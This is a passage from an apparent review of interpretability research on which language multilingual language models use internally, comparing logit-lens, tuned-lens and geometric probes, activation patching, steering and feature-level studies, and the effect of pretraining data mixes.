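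A hidden state can also clearly encode the input language even when the model isn't "working in" that language. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to identify a sentence's language from the hidden state at its last token. They tested six models and five languages. Accuracy averaged about 20% before the first layer, the same as guessing, and rose by 76 percentage points after it. A large jump is expected, because before the first layer the last token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. But accuracy remained high in nearly all later layers, so a geometric probe can almost always find the input language.

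### One hidden state, three readings

A small invented example shows how the probes can disagree without any of them malfunctioning. Suppose that a model is reading French and is about to write *lac* ("lake"), and that a middle-layer hidden state has just three entries:

$$h = (1,\; 2,\; 1)$$

The first entry of *h* represents the language of the text, the second represents the idea of a lake, and the third represents a preference for English or French words. The French cloud is centred at (1, 0, 0) and the English cloud at (−1, 0, 0), both with a variance of 1 in every direction. The squared distance from *h* is 5 to the French centre and 9 to the English one. French is therefore $e^{(9-5)/2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as English, and the geometric probe gives French a probability of 88%.

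Now suppose the unembedding matrix has the row (0, 2, 1) for "lake" and (0, 2, −1) for *lac*. Both rows start with 0, so the first entry doesn't affect either score. Without the normalisation, "lake" scores 5 and *lac* scores 3, so the logit lens again makes the English word 7.4 times as probable as the French one.

A tuned lens could learn to subtract twice the first entry from the third. The state becomes (1, 2, −1), the scores swap, and the lens returns *lac*. On English text, where the first entry is −1, the same correction makes "lake" even more likely. The correction therefore improves predictions in both languages and entirely removes the lean toward English seen with the logit lens.

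### Twelve models compared

In September 2026, Bayazit and colleagues published a comparison of the three probes across as many as 12 models and 27 languages. For each layer, they summarised the estimates with four measures:

- **Entropy**, here over languages instead of tokens, is high when a probe spreads its probability over several of them.
- **Dominance**, $\max_\ell q(\ell)$, is the probability of the top language.
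- **Pivot rate** is the share of prompts for which the top language differs from the language of the task.
- **Agreement** is the share of cases in which two probes choose the same top language.

In the invented example, the logit lens and the geometric probe both have a dominance of 0.88 and the same entropy. But only the lens reading counts as a pivot, and their agreement is zero.

The word-by-word method of the previous section needs a known answer, so it doesn't work on open-ended text. Bayazit and colleagues instead used the lenses to generate short continuations from a middle layer, then classified them with GlotLID, a language-identification program. They fitted the tuned lens on text balanced across 27 languages, which avoids the problem of a lens trained mainly on English.

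On 882 exam-style prompts in ten non-English languages, the raw logit lens gave English much more probability than the other probes did. In the later layers, the tuned lens and the geometric probe both favoured the language of the prompt. The logit lens and the geometric probe differed most in models with moderate multilingual ability, between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the logit lens still gave English high probability where the geometric probe already favoured the prompt's language.

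The tuned lens and the geometric probe both disagree with the logit lens, but this does not settle the question because both are biased towards the prompt's language. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, and the geometric probe is trained on states labelled by input language. When a French prompt calls for a French continuation, both tend to indicate French, whatever happens in the intermediate layers.

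The geometric probe also gave different results for each model. In Llama-2-7B and Aya-23-8B, dominance fell sharply in the early layers and recovered in the middle-to-late layers, as if the languages mixed and then separated again. Llama-2's pivots were split between English and other languages, while in Aya-23 pivots to English rose markedly but temporarily. In Apertus-8B, dominance stayed low until the late layers, and the pivots were almost entirely to languages other than English. OLMo-2-7B hardly mixed languages.

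OLMo-2 may keep its languages separate because it has learned to share little between them. It is an English-centred model, and it answered only 33.8% of questions correctly on a multilingual test, compared with 53.1% for Apertus, so its result may not support the input-language hypothesis, which holds that a model prompted in French, for example, works in French throughout.

The subject of the questions made little difference to the results. A longer list of candidate languages lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as expected when a probe divides its probability among more languages. Pivot rates from studies with different lists are therefore not directly comparable.

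### Changes during and after pretraining

OLMo-2 and Apertus have public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Bayazit and colleagues compared ten checkpoints from each model, matched by the amount of training text, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. They counted a pivot only if the probe gave the other language a probability of at least 0.6.

For OLMo-2, the geometric probe showed well-separated languages from the first checkpoint. The decoding probe's readings took the first 20–30% of training to settle, and its pivot rate then rose slowly while the geometric probe's stayed low. In Apertus, both probes changed abruptly between about 20% and 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers was around 0.9. In both models, most of the change occurred in the late layers. The probes agreed poorly throughout training, especially for Apertus, so undertraining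 alone does not explain their disagreement.

Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning to push the hidden states towards English, because instruction data are often less multilingual than pretraining data, but they found little systematic shift. The original and instruction-tuned versions differed much less than checkpoints did from one another. This makes it less likely that ordinary fine-tuning reshapes the internal language, but none of the models had gone through the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning traces.

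Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the candidate languages did not include mathematics or code, which make up much of a typical reasoning trace. The study also had no causal experiments or known true answer to check the probes against, so it can show that they disagree but not which, if any, correctly describes the model's computation.

### Which logit-lens findings hold up

Bayazit and colleagues reproduced the basic observation from Llama-2 in tasks with fixed answers. Results from the two probes also partly match for Aya-23. Trinley and colleagues used the logit lens and found related languages, such as Japanese during translation from English to Chinese, but these were weaker than English. Consistent with this, the geometric probe showed a temporary rise in English pivots.

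The lens shows that the unembedding matrix matches hidden states in Llama-2's middle layers more closely to English words than to their equivalents in other languages. It does not show that the model "works in English" in those layers. The lens misses much of the hidden state, so its result is compatible both with a geometric probe that returns French and with the English-leaning concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed.

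The lens shows no dominant language in the first of their three phases, but judging by Kim and Lee's classifiers, the input language is probably still easy to recover there.

Schut and colleagues' estimates of the share of words routed through English are harder to defend as absolute figures, because they come from the raw lens on open-ended text, where its English readings are strongest. Their ranking of models is more informative, but it depends on the lens being about equally biased in all four. This is doubtful, because in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model the lens often returned the input token itself in more than half of the layers, so it showed something quite different there than in GPT-2.

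## What changing the hidden states shows

A hidden state can contain information that a probe can find but the model never uses. Kim and Lee's classifiers recovered the input language from almost every layer, but later layers may not depend on that information. To find out what later layers depend on, researchers change a hidden state in the middle of a run and see how the output changes.

### Activation patching

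The most direct way to do this is activation patching, which needs a source prompt and a target prompt:

1. Run the model on the source prompt *S* and save the hidden state at position *i′* after layer *j*.
2. Run the model on the target prompt *T* up to the same layer, and overwrite the state at position *i* with the saved one:

$$h_i^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and compare the output with what the model produces for *T* without the patch.

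If the output moves towards the expected output for the source prompt, the copied state contained the relevant information and the later layers used it. The logit lens can't show this because it skips the later layers.

The simplest patch replaces the state at only one position. Later layers can still draw on the other positions, which belong to the target prompt, so any information that hasn't reached the patched position by layer *j* will still come from the target. Researchers can repeat the experiment at every layer to see when each piece of information arrives at that position, but this doesn't show where the model computed it. A patch with no effect is hard to interpret, because the information may be at another position or at several positions.

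### Swapping the language and the concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied patching to the kind of translation prompt that Wendler and colleagues had studied with the logit lens. In one experiment, the source prompt asked for a German word such as *Buch* ("book") in Italian, and the target prompt asked for a French word such as *citron* ("lemon") in Chinese. They copied the state at the last token, one layer at a time, in the smallest Llama-2. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the most probable answer depended on the layer:

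- With a patch at layers 0–11, the model still answered 柠檬, the Chinese for "lemon".
- At layers 12–16, it answered *limone*, the Italian for "lemon".
- From about layer 16 onwards, it answered *libro*, the Italian for "book".

*Limone* is not the correct answer to either prompt. The state copied at layers 12–16 must have contained the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book, so the later layers combined that instruction with the concept "lemon" from the target prompt. At the earliest layers, the last position seems to hold little beyond the layout of the prompt. When the source prompt kept the layout but listed random words in random languages, patching up to layer 11 did not make the output worse.

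Dumas and colleagues got the opposite combination, the source concept in the target language, by patching the word to be translated instead of the end of the prompt. They replaced the states for *citron* with those for *Buch* at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese for "book".

One can therefore change the language and the concept independently. The swaps don't show how the model stores the concept, because two different accounts predict them. The model might represent *Buch* as the sum of a concept and a language, $z_C + z_\ell$, and need only one procedure for expressing concepts in Chinese. Or it might store "the German word *Buch*" as a single code that it can't take apart, and use a separate translation procedure for every pair of languages.

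The two accounts disagree about what happens when one averages the states for the same concept in *k* languages. If the parts are separate, the concept survives:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If a model represents the same concept differently in each language, averaging its hidden states across languages should mix representations that it cannot translate together, making the correct answer less probable. Dumas and colleagues averaged over source prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words, and the correct Chinese answer became more probable. Averaging over five different German-to-Italian prompts brought no such gain, so the improvement came from using several languages. The researchers compare this to a majority vote, in which the other languages can compensate when the model maps one language's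 word poorly to the concept.

The averaging result also held in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B. The *limone* effect was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, which suggests that these models encode language and concept in layers that are closer together. Dumas and colleagues also put the averaged states into a prompt asking for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to the dictionary's as the ones it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer.

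This is good evidence against separate concept codes for each language, but it doesn't rule out an English pivot. If the model converts *Buch*, *libro* and 书 into the same English-like code, averaging them would produce that same code, and the experiment would have the same result. None of the source prompts contained English, but the model could still build an English-like code from German text.

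Dumas and colleagues also tested only simple concepts, from a list of 200 things that one can picture. They didn't test words tied to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. The order in which language and concept appear may also depend on the task, since they note that parallel work on factual recall found the opposite order.

### Shared meaning beyond languages

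Models that store meaning separately from language might also share it between text and other kinds of data, as *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes. The hypothesis is that the intermediate layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are sentences, sums, programs, pictures or sounds. The idea of a hub comes from a theory about how the human brain stores meaning.

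For 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, the hidden states for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true even of BLOOM, which has no dominant training language. The states for "5+3" were also more similar to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value, although the two share no symbols. When Llama-2 processed a comma in a Python list, the logit lens often favoured the English word "and" before the last layers predicted the next piece of code.

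Similar states could be a by-product of training that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also intervened. They steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative sentiment while it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. A vector built from the English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as one built from the corresponding words in the language of the text. (Schut and colleagues, who steered towards particular words, had found that English vectors generally worked best.)

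Vectors built from English words also changed how models wrote code and arithmetic. In Python, `range(end)` counts from zero up to a limit, and `range(start, end)` also specifies where to begin. Wu and colleagues took 159 calls of the shorter form and added the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" at the opening bracket. Up to 67% of the calls then became `range(0, end)`. In arithmetic, a vector built from English number words made Llama models write sums like 4=1+2+1 instead of 4=1+3 in over 90% of 846 cases at the best setting.

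The arithmetic result is weaker evidence than it seems, because once the model has written 4=1+2, it can work out the missing 1 from that text without relying on the altered hidden state. An experiment with images by Wu and colleagues had a better control. They showed a model two colours and replaced the hidden states for one of them with a vector for the name of a third. At the best layers, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one correctly in over 80% of the 48 cases. If the vector had only made the model more likely to write the third colour's name, the answer for the untouched colour should often have been wrong.

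These interventions show that vectors derived from English predictably affect how models process non-English input. But the vectors used for programs, sums and pictures all came from English, so the experiments don't test whether vectors from other sources would work as well on English text. Wu and colleagues describe the shared space as "scaffolded" by the model's dominant language. In Baichuan-2, which was mainly a Chinese model, the lens favoured Chinese tokens in the middle layers even for English text.

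### The circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A steering vector changes a hidden state as a whole. To see which parts of the computation languages share, researchers can break it into features, which are units that each respond to something fairly specific, such as the idea of smallness or the presence of French text. Harrasse and colleagues do this with a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the feedforward networks in a model's layers (the part of each layer that works on one position at a time). If $h_k$ is the input to the network in layer *k*, the features $z_k$ and the approximate output of the network in layer *j* are

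$$z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{k} h_k + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{k}\right), \qquad \hat{m}_j = \sum_{k \le j} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to j} z_k + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{j}$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and training penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, so only a few are active on any token. Researchers can then trace which features influence one another and switch them on or off.

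Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports results from using this approach on the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness. The model then expressed that concept in the language of the question.

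The researchers changed the operation, the concept and the language separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". Replacing the early features that register the language of the text changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The synonym features only worked at unnaturally high strengths, starting at about four times their normal activity, though this threshold was similar in all three languages.

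English is still the default in these circuits, because the shared meaning leads to an English word unless something redirects it. The shared features for "large" have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language. Features for English quotation marks mostly work indirectly, by suppressing features that would inhibit the English word and promote foreign ones.

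Harrasse and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in much smaller models. In the last layers, a few features were active on at least half the tokens in a given language, and the dominant language had fewer of these features than the others. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made the word in the new language rank much higher, but making that word the top prediction usually took further adjustments.

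The Claude circuits come from a few short prompts, and Anthropic says that even for these the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. A reasoning trace of several thousand words was far too long for the method to analyse at the time.

### English before content

If English is the model's default, it should be available before the model settles on another language. Qian and Scherrer designed a patching study to reveal this order. In ordinary patching, a copied state can improve a translation either because it contains the meaning of the sentence or because it contains something more general, such as an instruction to write English. Their study dealt with this ambiguity.

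They took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for instance well from Hindi to English and badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then patched the last token of the prompt in the bad run, at one layer at a time, using four kinds of donor:

- A matched donor is the state from the good run for the same sentence.
- A shuffled donor is the state from the good run for a different sentence.
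- A mean donor is the average state over all the good runs, rescaled to a normal length.
- An additive donor leaves the bad run's own state in place and adds the difference between the average good state and the average bad state:

$$h_{\text{bad}} \leftarrow h_{\text{bad}} + \left(\bar{h}_{\text{good}} - \bar{h}_{\text{bad}}\right)$$

Only the matched donor is specific to the sentence being translated, so an effect that all four donors produce must come from something other than that sentence's content.

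In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the switch to English was an effect of this kind. Qian and Scherrer took 980 cases in which the good run was into English and compared the patched output with a correct English translation, scoring the overlap in characters and words. Patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. The gain in score rose from 6–8 points at layer 15 to 28–32 at layer 16 for all four donors, and at layer 16 the matched and shuffled donors differed by only 0.02 points. Depending on the language pair, 68–94% of the outputs ended up in English. Changing one vector while the model chose its first token was enough to set the language of the whole translation.

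The donor's content began to affect the output one layer later, at layer 17. When both translations were into the same language, the matched donor at that layer improved the score by 1.8 points, and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4. The difference was much clearer on 943 multiple-choice reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed at about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

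Most other target languages had a weaker effect, and only at layers 22–24. A patch from a translation into Chinese switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases. Switches between closely related languages were rare, at 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The logit lens showed similar timing. For translation from English to Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a total probability of 5–10% up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% by the end.

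The order was the same in two other models, although the layers differed:

| Model | Number of layers | English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English built up gradually over layers 10–13, and the matched donor already had a very small advantage at layer 13, so the first two stages overlap a little.

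Calling the early signal a default is partly an interpretation. The donors that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English, so their success alone shows only that the request had reached the last token by layer 16. The evidence for a default is that requests for languages such as Chinese and Russian took effect much later. Qian and Scherrer place other high-resource Latin-script languages in the same early group as English, so the early signal isn't purely English. This grouping would fit the experiment by Dumas and colleagues, in which a request for Italian took effect before the concept arrived.

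The lens provides some further support. During translation from English to Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose to 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33. But the source sentence was in English, so some of that probability could be left over from the input. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping English out of their prompts.

### A signal that features miss

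Qian and Scherrer also tried to find the features behind these switches. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the hidden state itself from a small number of features. In Gemma, the 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of the average difference between the good and bad states at layer 13. This share fell to 48% and 54% at layers 15 and 16, where the switch to English happens, then recovered to 76% at layer 17.

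Manipulating the features also failed to switch the model to English. Qian and Scherrer removed features associated with the original language, added ones associated with English, or did both, and the share of English outputs stayed at 0–5%. The matched, mean and additive donors produced 76–97% English outputs at the same point. The vector that switches the model to English is therefore easy to calculate as a difference between averages, but Qian and Scherrer found no small set of features that corresponds to it.

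For closely related languages, the pattern was reversed. At layers 24–25, the features accounted for 91–95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish and between Ukrainian and Russian, but changing them did not switch the language. Even copying the complete state barely switched it. The language may be determined at other positions, or at several layers at once, and the last token may only reflect it. Finding a clear "Swedish" feature in a hidden state therefore does not, on its own, show that the feature makes the model write Swedish.

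Features were more useful for locating content. When Qian and Scherrer removed the sentence-specific features from the matched donor, the donor worked 4.6 points better at layer 16 but 3.6 points worse at layer 17 and 18.5 points worse at layer 28, as one would expect if the content becomes important at layer 17.

These results don't contradict the successful language swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which changed a different kind of feature in the first few layers. A swap may also fail because the features represent the hidden states poorly. The autoencoders reconstructed 90–96% of Gemma's hidden states but only 45–73% of Qwen's and 26–55% of Llama's, so little can be concluded from the feature experiments on those two models.

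### How a default can coexist with shared meaning

A simple model shows why these findings are compatible. Suppose that a word's score is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{score}(C, \ell) = m_C + b_\ell + s_\ell$$

Here $m_C$ is the support for the concept *C*, which is the same in every language. The constant $b_\ell$ is the advantage that language $\ell$ has regardless of the prompt, and $s_\ell$ is the support it gets from the current prompt. As an invented example, suppose *b* is 2 for English and 0 for French. Before any signal for French arrives, "lake" scores 2 points higher than *lac*, which makes it about 7 times as probable. If the later layers then add 5 points for French, *lac* scores 3 points higher and is about 20 times as probable. The concept stays the same throughout, and the model never translates an English word into French.

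In this picture, the logit lens shows English in the middle layers because it reads the scores before the support for French is complete. Averaging over languages preserves the concept because they all share $m_C$. Claude's strong connections from shared features to English words would be one source of *b*.

It is still unclear whether $m_C$ is really neutral. Training mostly on English could shape which concepts a model distinguishes, so the model might poorly represent a French idea that has no good English equivalent. The patching experiments could not have detected this because they used concepts that have an ordinary word in every language tested.

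The picture also suggests that the written text should drift towards English, the default, when support for the intended language is weak. The experiments hint at this, since Gemma translates into Kashmiri so badly that almost any donor could pull its output away from that language. However, Qian and Scherrer worked with pretrained models and outputs of about a sentence, so it is unknown whether the same order of events holds in a long reasoning trace from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

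### Larger models and separate languages

If meaning passes through a shared space, a model should give the same answer to a question in any language. Lim and colleagues point out that even large models often don't. In their multiple-choice tests, larger models were more accurate but not much more consistent across languages. Lim and colleagues argue that the larger models rely more on separate regions of hidden states, called subspaces, for individual languages, and that this prevents knowledge learned in one language from helping in another.

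Besides giving lens readings from the larger Gemma model, Lim and colleagues compare languages. In the smaller models, the more the middle layers leaned towards words in the prompt's language over English ones, the less accurate and consistent the answers in that language tended to be. On a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation between this leaning and consistency was −0.4 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and zero for the 32-billion-parameter version. They suggest that a larger model has room to store the same knowledge several times over. On a commonsense test with only ten languages, however, the correlation was about −0.9 for every size of Qwen.

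Lim and colleagues also built a steering vector for each language by averaging the difference between the last-token states for 50 questions in English and for the same questions in that language. Adding two to three times this vector made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 more accurate on new questions and its answers more consistent with its English ones. Subtracting the vector reduced both accuracy and consistency. Larger models benefited less, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen sometimes became more consistent but less accurate. This pattern would fit larger models depending less on a shared space. As the researchers acknowledge, it could also mean that larger models had less room to improve, or that a single added vector is too crude for them.

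The steering result is the strongest part of their case, because it shows that moving a small model's states towards English affects its answers. The claim about size depends more on the logit lens. The prompts contained the answers in the original language but not in English, so a model preparing to repeat part of the prompt would also appear to favour the original language. All the models received the same prompts, so this can't fully explain the difference between sizes unless larger models start preparing the repeated wording at an earlier layer.

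Anthropic reports the opposite trend, with the share of features common to different languages over twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The two studies may have measured different things. A larger model could share more features across languages and still carry a stronger signal for the language of the prompt, which the lens would pick up. Separate concept codes for each language would be a more radical difference, but size alone doesn't seem to produce them. Llama-2-70B, which is larger than any model Lim and colleagues tested, still translated better when Dumas and colleagues gave it a concept averaged over several languages.

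## How the pretraining mix shapes the internal language

The obvious explanation for a model defaulting to English is that it saw more English than anything else in pretraining. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) review earlier work in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* and conclude that pivots follow from the composition of the training data. This is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from comparing finished models that differ in many ways besides their training data.

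### How a data share could become a default

Suppose a hidden state shows that the next word should mean "flower" but contains no information about which language to write it in. The prediction that minimises the training loss then matches how often each language's word appears in the corpus. If concept *C* appears $n_{C,\ell}$ times in language $\ell$, then

$$P(\ell \mid C) = \frac{n_{C,\ell}}{\sum_k n_{C,k}}, \qquad b_{\text{en}} - b_{\text{zh}} = \ln\frac{n_{C,\text{en}}}{n_{C,\text{zh}}}$$

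where $b_\ell$ is again the advantage that a language has regardless of the prompt. If flowers come up equally often in Llama-2's English and Chinese text (89.7% and 0.13% of the corpus), "flower" is about 690 times as common as 花 and starts with an advantage of 6.5 points. In a corpus split evenly between two languages, neither has an advantage. (Strictly, this applies only to the model's final prediction, because pretraining doesn't directly score what a lens reads from the middle layers.)

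This advantage depends on the languages' relative shares, not on the size of the corpus. The absolute number of tokens matters more for how well the model learns each language. A word that makes up one in every 100,000 tokens would appear about 18 million times in Llama-2's English text and 26,000 times in its Chinese text. Those 26,000 occurrences may be enough to learn the Chinese word well, even though the English one remains the default.

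Shared parameters could make the effect stronger. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* found that models gradually develop a small core of parameters that isn't specific to any language. If most of the text that trains this core is English, the core may fit English distinctions best, even though the model uses it for every language.

English may also serve as a bridge between other languages. Diera and colleagues cite a finding by He and colleagues (2025) that models route through shared intermediate tokens when the source and target languages rarely occur together. For example, few documents contain both Estonian and Chinese, but many contain English and one of the two.

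### Percentage share and token count

Raising the share of English in a corpus of fixed size also removes text in other languages, so comparing such corpora doesn't show which change matters. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025) separates the two changes by training 1.1- and 3-billion-parameter models on 30 languages in two ways. In one set of runs, the corpus always totaled 100 billion tokens. In the other, the researchers kept the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English, up to a total of 225 billion. A corpus that was 60% English therefore contained 40 billion non-English tokens in the first set and 90 billion in the second.

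When the total amount of training text was fixed, the models' loss on non-English text was stable until English reached about 40% of the corpus, and then it rose. When the amount of non-English text was fixed instead, the loss hardly changed even at 60% English. This rise therefore seems to come from having too little text in the other languages, not from the high share of English. Scores on non-English benchmarks did not fall in either case.

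Foroutan and colleagues also asked whether English is a useful "pivot", meaning a well-represented language that helps a model learn others. They trained models on Slavic languages and languages in Cyrillic script, with English, Russian or an equal mix of the two as the main language. English and Russian worked about equally well when the main language made up no more than half of the corpus, even though Russian is related to many of the other languages. Russian was slightly better at 60% or more, when the other languages had very little text, and the mix of both gave the lowest loss.

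The researchers suggest that English text on the web is more diverse, which could compensate for its distance from Slavic languages. If so, English helps partly because of the quality of its data, not only the amount. The order of the data mattered little. Models trained only on English for the first quarter of training ended with about the same loss on other languages as models trained on every language from the start.

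These experiments measured loss and benchmark scores, not latent language. English text could teach a model facts and patterns useful in Ukrainian without the model converting Ukrainian into an English-like form. The finding that English is a good pivot in this sense is therefore not evidence that the hidden layers use it as a pivot language.

### English, Japanese and both

Models built for other languages offer a more direct test. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to three 13-billion-parameter models with 40 layers each. Llama-2 was trained mostly on English. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The token counts below follow from the shares and totals in the paper.

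| Model | English tokens | Japanese tokens | Latent language for Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | about 1,794 billion | about 2 billion | English |
| Swallow | about 1,804 billion | about 92 billion | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 150 billion | 150 billion | Mostly Japanese |

The test used 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, in the same kinds of translation, repetition and cloze tasks that Wendler and colleagues had used. When LLM-jp repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences, English was almost absent from its middle layers.

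Comparing Swallow with LLM-jp helps separate the effect of Japanese's share of the training data from the effect of its amount. Swallow was trained on about 60% as much Japanese as LLM-jp but 12 times as much English, and it still used English in its middle layers. A large amount of Japanese text evidently doesn't remove an English pivot on its own. Japanese also clearly appeared in the middle layers, although it made up only about 4% of all of Swallow's training data. It may have had more influence than its share suggests because it came late in training.

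The models also differ in vocabulary size, with 32,000 tokens in Llama-2, 43,176 in Swallow and 96,867 in LLM-jp. Zhong and colleagues calculated a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A word split into several tokens can therefore score lower than a word with its own token, even if the model represents both equally strongly. This could make Japanese look weaker in Llama-2 than it is.

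### Which latent language the model chooses

A model with two main languages could use either internally when it writes in a third. In the fill-in-the-blank task, Japanese was more prominent than English in LLM-jp's middle layers when the answer was in Chinese, and less prominent when it was in French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target. Swallow also used both languages but was less consistent. When it translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more prominent when the target was French. The researchers suspect its training text may have contained pairs of French and Chinese words, but could not verify this.

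The apparent Japanese signal for Chinese could partly reflect shared spellings. The words were chosen so that Japanese and simplified Chinese write them differently, such as 原則 and 原则 ("principle"), but 原則 is also the traditional Chinese spelling. This overlap is unlikely to explain the whole effect in a model trained almost entirely on Japanese and English, but it makes the exact probabilities hard to interpret.

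*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) expanded an earlier study by adding models for Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language, it compared an English-centred model that had been further trained in that language with a model trained from scratch on a mix of languages. In the fill-in-the-blank task, most of the further-trained models still relied mainly on English, although the language they specialised in appeared in early layers. The models trained from scratch mainly used their specialised language.

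Zhong and colleagues describe these mixes as roughly balanced, but some were not. Jais, the Arabic model, was trained on 59.0% English and 29.4% Arabic, so it should have favoured English if the language with the largest share always became the pivot. The paper does not list Jais as an exception to the pattern. The exception was the French model Lucie, which sometimes gave English words a higher probability despite nearly equal shares of English and French. The researchers attribute this to words spelled the same in both languages.

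In translation, the internal language depended on the prompt as well as the training mix. In the Japanese models, Japanese was more probable in the earlier intermediate layers when the source language was closer to Japanese, and in the later ones when the target language was closer. The model trained from scratch tended to use one latent language at a time, whereas Swallow mixed English and Japanese. When Swallow translated the French *préparation* into Chinese, the lens showed both 準備 and the beginning of the English word.

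The pretraining mix may influence the model's answers as well as its internal language. Zhong and colleagues asked questions about "our country", where the intended country depended on the language of the question. When asked in Japanese for the country's official language, Llama-2 answered "English", while the two Japanese models answered "Japanese". Over 49 such questions, Llama-2's middle layers favoured answers about the United States for longer than the Japanese models' layers did. This suggests that the content shared between languages isn't completely neutral. However, a model trained on more Japanese text also has more chances to learn what Japanese speakers usually mean by "our country", whatever its latent language is.

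### Aya-23 and the problem with released models

Trinley and colleagues compared Aya-23-8B, in which they found related languages alongside a stronger English signal, with Llama 3.1-8B, whose training tokens were only about 8% multilingual. Across 54 translation tasks, they added up the lens probability of each of 13 languages over all layers. The totals differed significantly between Aya and Llama for eight languages. The output language significantly affected the totals for 12 languages, while the input language did so for only seven.

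Their third model, Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, favoured Chinese in most layers even when it translated from English. This is a much stronger change than Zhong and colleagues saw in most of their further-trained models. But its developers had also added about 20,000 vocabulary tokens and trained it on millions of Chinese instructions and responses, so its preference for Chinese can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

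Similarity between languages can matter regardless of the pretraining mix. In a separate experiment, Trinley and colleagues combined words from two languages in each text and measured which neurons (single units inside a layer) were active. The neurons activated by different French-based texts overlapped slightly more than those activated by different Chinese-based texts, even in the model specialised in Chinese. This may be because three of the five languages mixed into the texts use the Latin script, as French does.

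Post-training can change the lens readings even when the pretraining mix stays the same. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, trained Mistral-7B to translate 20,000 product reviews from Swahili and Hindi into English. The training data contained no sentiment labels. When the model then classified the sentiment of reviews in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, the lens showed substantially more English in its middle layers than before the training. Bayazit and colleagues had found little effect from ordinary instruction tuning, so the kind of post-training probably matters.

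Many developers also don't publish how much of their pretraining data is in each language. Zhong and colleagues could find no figures for the Chinese model Baichuan2, and Aya-23's corpus isn't public. Bayazit and colleagues therefore ranked models by their accuracy on multilingual exam questions. Accuracy also depends on model size, data quality and post-training, so a weaker English signal in the more accurate models doesn't necessarily come from a smaller share of English in the pretraining data.

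Even the number of training languages is a poor guide to each language's share of the corpus. In another set of runs, Foroutan and colleagues increased the number of non-English languages from 25 to 400 while keeping English at 40% of the corpus. We therefore can't tell from Schut and colleagues' ranking of models whether the share of English or the number of other languages made the difference.

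### Adding languages to an English model

Experiments that start from one model avoid many of these problems. Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, trained a 24-layer model from scratch on English Wikipedia. They then froze its layers and added adapters, small networks that change the hidden state after each layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$$

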